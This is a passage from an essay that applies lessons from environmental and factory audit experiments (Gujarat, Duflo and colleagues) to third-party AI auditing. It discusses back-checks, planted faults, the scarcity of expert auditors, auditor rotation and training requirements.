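The findings about choosing and paying auditors probably apply to AI, because they depend on who can dismiss the auditor. It is less clear that the Gujarat remedy would work as well, because it relied on a second team getting roughly the right answer by repeating a standard measurement. Back-checks would catch AI auditors who skip or invent tests. In the hospital example, however, a back-check of the March audit would only have confirmed that the model refused nearly all single requests.

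Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical alternative, in which whoever commissions the audit secretly changes something and sees whether the auditor reports it. They considered this unnecessary in Gujarat because pollution varies on its own and the colleges could measure it. In a real AI audit, whoever commissions it could plant a fault without telling the auditor.

A second team can back-check an AI audit months later, even when the public is already using a newer version of the model, because the developer can keep an exact copy of the one the auditor tested. A plant's emissions, by contrast, may differ from one week to the next. The second team's results would come too late to affect the first release, but they would still show how far to trust the auditor's next verdict. They would have to arrive faster than the PCAOB's reports on its 2025 inspections of the Big Four, which appeared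 in August 2026.

The shortage of experts is a more serious problem. Gujarat had 42 working audit firms in the first year of the trial, and more of them wanted to join than the researchers needed. Suppose only six organisations can test a model's biological safeguards, two have business ties to the developer and two are busy. Choosing randomly between the remaining two gives little protection if both hope to work for the developer later. One might also have to check the other's work, and each would have a reason to be lenient. Government bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute could do the back-checks instead, much as colleges did in Gujarat, where they never competed with the firms for audits.

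Rotation would also be more disruptive in AI. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where they need time to learn a client's systems. In the factory study, audits recorded only 4% fewer violations when an auditor returned. An AI evaluator who has to spend half of a short assessment learning how a developer's tools work could easily miss more than that. A regulator could keep most of a team for a second audit and replace one or two members, although the factory study did not test whether this prevents the drop in recorded violations.

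Rules that require years of experience are the hardest to transfer to AI auditing. A locked fire exit looks much the same as it did in 2004, so what a factory inspector learned then is still useful. An AI auditor's skill at testing one generation of models may be much less useful on the next, and few people have even five years of relevant experience. The factory study better supports short courses in specific skills, which teachers can revise as models change. But it found only that trained auditors reported more violations, so a regulator would still need to test whether a course helps people find faults in current models.
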